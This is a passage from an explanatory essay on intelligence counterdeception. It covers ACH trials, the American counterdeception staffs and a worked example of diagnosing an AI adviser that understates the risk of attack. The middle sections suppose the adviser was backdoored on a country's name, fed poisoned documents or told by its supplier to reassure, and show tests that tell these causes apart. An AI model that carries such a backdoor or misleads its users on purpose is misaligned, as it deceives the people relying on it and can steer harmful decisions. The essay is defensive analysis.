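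Dhami and her colleagues ran a better trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to be trained in ACH and use it, while the other half worked however they liked. Everyone judged which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. The analysts knew how common each fact was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

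Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose Conda (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). With so few analysts, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29. The trial gives no evidence of a useful benefit but cannot rule one out. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities given by the same 50 analysts and found the group without ACH slightly more accurate. The ACH group was better at recognising which facts were useful.

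One reason may be that ACH has no step for base rates. Only three of the analysts using it took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the others. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored their sizes would have judged the Acanda tribe most likely, at 36%, when its real probability was 8%.

The scoring rule also discards information. In the version taught to these analysts, each item gets a score from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), but only the negative scores count. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, the rule prefers a hypothesis with almost nothing in its favour and one mildly unfavourable item to a hypothesis with four strongly favourable items and one strongly unfavourable one. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule, and most counted both kinds of evidence. A defender of ACH could therefore say that the trial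 tested the training more than the method. But the results a service gets from ACH will depend on how its staff actually use it.

The trial is also weak evidence about deception, because in its scenario the captive had been given a truth serum and analysts were told to treat the information as accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) came closer to real intelligence work by giving 227 participants evidence of varying reliability. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (Wilcox and Mandel, 2024) reviewed six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and may even reduce it, although parts of it might help. Mandel co-wrote several of the trials, so the review is not independent.

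A statistical correction worked much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent with one another, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%. A service may therefore gain more from asking several analysts separately than from teaching one analyst to fill in a table. But averaging does not remove an error that all the analysts share, so it would help little if they had all read output from the same manipulated adviser.

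### An AI adviser that plays down a build-up

The table can still help people decide what to check next. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends using it in cyber incidents to direct investigators towards evidence that would clearly disprove a hypothesis.

Suppose an AI adviser puts the risk of attack from a neighbouring country at 10% while troops gather on the border. Analysts using separate sources put it at 40%. There are at least six possible explanations:

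- The adviser may underestimate build-ups in general, which would be an honest error.
- It may have learned a shortcut (a natural Trojan) from years of harmless exercises by this country.
- Someone may have tampered with the sensor data.
- The documents it reads may include forgeries.
- Someone may have trained it to play down this country, whose name would then be the trigger of a backdoor.
- The supplier's instructions may tell it to be reassuring about this country.

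In the table below, a plus means an observation fits the explanation, and a minus means it counts against it. The staff remove the documents in the third row and leave them out for later tests.

| Observation | Honest error | Learned shortcut | Tampered sensor data | Poisoned documents | Backdoor | Supplier instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser says 10%, the analysts 40% | + | + | + | + | + | + |
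| A separate radar satellite counts the same number of vehicles as the adviser's feed | + | + | − | + | + | + |
| With all documents removed, the estimate stays at 10% | + | + | + | − | + | + |
| With only the country's name changed, it rises to 40% | − | + | − | − | + | + |
| With plain instructions in place of the supplier's, it stays at 10% | + | + | + | + | + | − |
| After retraining without 200 examples about exercises that never took place, it rises to 40% | − | − | − | − | + | − |

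The disagreement that started the investigation is consistent with every hypothesis, so it cannot show what went wrong. The radar count tests only for faults in the sensor data, and removing the documents tests mainly for faults in the documents. Changing the country's name separates faults that depend on the country from those that don't. After the first five observations, no evidence counts against either the shortcut or the backdoor. Both are in the model's weights and respond to the country's name, so only the history of the training data can distinguish them.

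Base rates can separate explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose the service starts with 60% for honest error, 25% for a shortcut, 5% each for tampered sensor data and poisoned documents, 3% for the instructions and 2% for a backdoor. Suppose also that a plus means the observation had a 90% chance of occurring under that explanation, and a minus means a 10% chance. After five observations, the shortcut is at 73%, honest error at 20% and the backdoor at 6%, even though the shortcut and the backdoor have identical columns.

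The retraining result then raises the probability of a backdoor to 36%, still below the 50% for the shortcut. If such a result had only a 2% chance of occurring without a backdoor, the probability of a backdoor would rise to 74%. The service therefore needs to know how often a contractor's data contains invented examples for innocent reasons, such as a worker making them up to finish sooner.

The table assumes a single cause. An adversary who both planted documents and installed a backdoor would defeat the third test, because the backdoor would keep the estimate low after the documents were gone. A careful analyst would add a column for that combination.

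A commander facing a possible attack cannot wait for retraining. The radar check should come early because it shows whether analysts can safely go back to the adviser's raw feed. Changing the country's name takes minutes, and if the estimate jumps, that is enough reason to stop using the adviser for this country, whatever the cause. A customer who cannot see the instructions or the training data may never find that cause.

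### The rise and fall of the American staffs

Someone has to run such checks, but few analysts have the time or the authority. Bruce's history describes how the United States twice built a staff for this work and let it decline each time. Bruce took part in both attempts.

Before the 1980s, American intelligence produced occasional studies of Soviet deception, but the only organisation devoted to it was the Air Force group that later found the bunkers near Moscow. William Casey, who became director of the CIA in 1981, had served in wartime intelligence and collected books on deception. In 1982 the CIA set up the Foreign Intelligence Capabilities Group, which had fewer than ten analysts. President Reagan was also interested in the subject, and in 1983 he ordered the agencies to assign people to it. A committee covering all the agencies followed in 1984, and a seven-day training course in 1985.

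Some officers resisted because they remembered Angleton, but other managers wanted to protect their budgets or thought the work was a favour to conservative politicians. In 1984, about 75 senior officials and experts met for two days to argue about whether the Soviet Union had ever attempted strategic deception against the United States, or even could. Few, if any, changed their minds, and Bruce sorted them into believers, non-believers and agnostics in his report to Casey.

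Casey left in January 1987, and the CIA soon broke up the group and reassigned its posts. The CIA later dropped the course, citing a lack of interest. James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, compared this to a navy that didn't teach its sailors to swim. He ordered the agencies to rebuild, and members of Congress pressed them to. A new committee ran a graduate programme that began with 12 students in 2002 and eventually had more than 750 graduates. Other parts of the effort began to decline in the early 2000s, and the programme closed in 2015.

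Bruce gives three reasons for the decline. The work combined collection, analysis and counterintelligence, so it never fitted into one department. Managers also came to believe that every analyst could do it, which made specialists seem unnecessary. And money went to countering terrorism and other immediate threats instead. His account suggests a further reason, which is that a counterdeception staff becomes unpopular when it reveals that colleagues were fooled, as happened with Rabta.

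His case for rebuilding is weaker on results. Most of the achievements he lists are courses, committees, estimates and awards, and he describes few deceptions that the staffs caught. Secrecy may partly explain this. He also studied eight major intelligence failures and found that deception contributed to six, but studying only failures cannot show how many a counterdeception staff would have prevented. The second effort was near its peak in 2002, when American intelligence misjudged Iraq's weapons. In the Curveball case, some analysts were too ready to suspect deception.

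### A staff without a permanent accuser

Heuer argued for a counterdeception staff in 1981, shortly before the CIA created one. He thought individual analysts should normally test the deception hypothesis themselves, using tools such as tables. But he thought some questions were too large for one person, such as whether the Soviet Union had misled the United States about its missiles during arms control talks. No single analyst could make the strongest case both for and against deception, and people find it very hard to see familiar data in a new way without support from their organisation. He also thought the staff should not become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate.

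A counterdeception staff that alleges deception in nearly every case gives commanders little information. Suppose, for illustration, that deception occurs in 10% of the cases a staff reviews. If the staff alleges it in 95% of the deceptive cases and 90% of the honest ones, it will miss little, but each allegation raises the probability of deception only from 10% to 10.5%, and commanders would be right to ignore it. A staff that alleges deception in 60% of the deceptive cases and 5% of the honest ones will miss more, but its allegations raise the probability to 57%, which is high enough to deserve commanders' attention.

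An organisation may accidentally give its counterdeception staff a reason to see deception in honest sources by tying the staff's budget to the deceptions it finds. The organisation can counter this by giving equal credit for clearing an honest source, rotating analysts through the staff, and tracking how often the staff's judgements are right. The staff needs access to raw material and the right to have its case heard, but it doesn't need the power to discard a source. That decision is better left to someone who also bears the loss if the source was good.

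Bruce offers three ways to organise the work: separate units, small cells that support several teams, or specialists inside ordinary teams. He thinks the last may be the weakest unless managers are strongly committed to it. A small cell seems the best fit for AI advisers because the work needs both regional analysts, who know which judgements an enemy would want to change, and engineers, who know how to test a model.

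At the end of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues similarly recommended that organisations have a dedicated AI red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, or a certification body that tests models before critical use. They also called for provenance checks and continuous monitoring. Hershkovitz's recommendations start with data provenance instead. The two approaches complement each other because testing a model does not cover the documents it processes later.

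A red team can also end up reporting manipulation in every large model it examines, because all of them have faults. One safeguard would be to give the team a blind test once or twice a year, with clean models included as in TrojAI, and to count its false alarms as well as its detections.

### After a bad adviser is exposed

Beliefs created by a manipulated adviser can persist after it is removed, just as impressions in the experiment with suicide notes persisted after people learned that the evidence was worthless. Heuer tentatively suggests that people build a causal story around evidence, and the story still seems plausible when the evidence is gone. For example, an analyst who reads that a neighbour's army is short of fuel may think of a cause, such as sanctions or a refinery fire. The analyst still has that cause in mind after the report is withdrawn, which makes the shortage seem likely.

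Real cases are harder than laboratory ones because the evidence is seldom so completely discredited. Heuer imagines an officer who hears that one of his agents is under enemy control. The officer can tell himself that the agent's information was true anyway, or doubt the report about the agent. Users of an AI adviser could make the same excuses, and the first would often be correct, since a manipulated adviser gives mostly honest answers.

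When an AI adviser is found to have been manipulated, somebody has to find the judgements that depended on it and have them redone, preferably by people who never saw its answers. A notice telling staff to disregard the adviser is not enough. Despite a formal warning, analysts reused the report of the defector who had seemed to support Curveball.

That requires the organisation to log questions and answers and to know who read each answer, which reports cited it, and which later reports and decisions relied on those reports. It should also record what the analyst thought before seeing the answer and what other evidence there was at the time. The earlier estimate gives reviewers a starting point that the adviser did not influence. It also discourages them from reversing everything the adviser said, which would replace many correct judgements with wrong ones.

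An ACH table is useful here even if it did not improve the original judgement. Heuer recommends keeping it as a record of how the analyst reached a conclusion. Reviewers can delete the adviser's row and see whether the conclusion changes. They should also check the other rows, because an analyst who trusted the adviser may have scored the rest of the evidence to match the adviser's output.

The adviser's answers may also remain in other systems. If staff saved its summaries in the document store, the replacement adviser will use them as sources. Developers may also have used them to train another model. Every generated document needs a permanent label identifying the system and version that produced it, so staff can find and remove all the copies.

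No organisation could redo everything, since an adviser that answers 100,000 questions a day will produce 73 million answers in two years. But if one in a thousand concerned the affected country, and one in a hundred of those reached a finished report, there would be 730 answers to review. At five hours each, the work would take 3,650 hours, or about two years for one analyst and about ten weeks for ten. They could start with decisions that are still reversible, such as where troops are stationed now.
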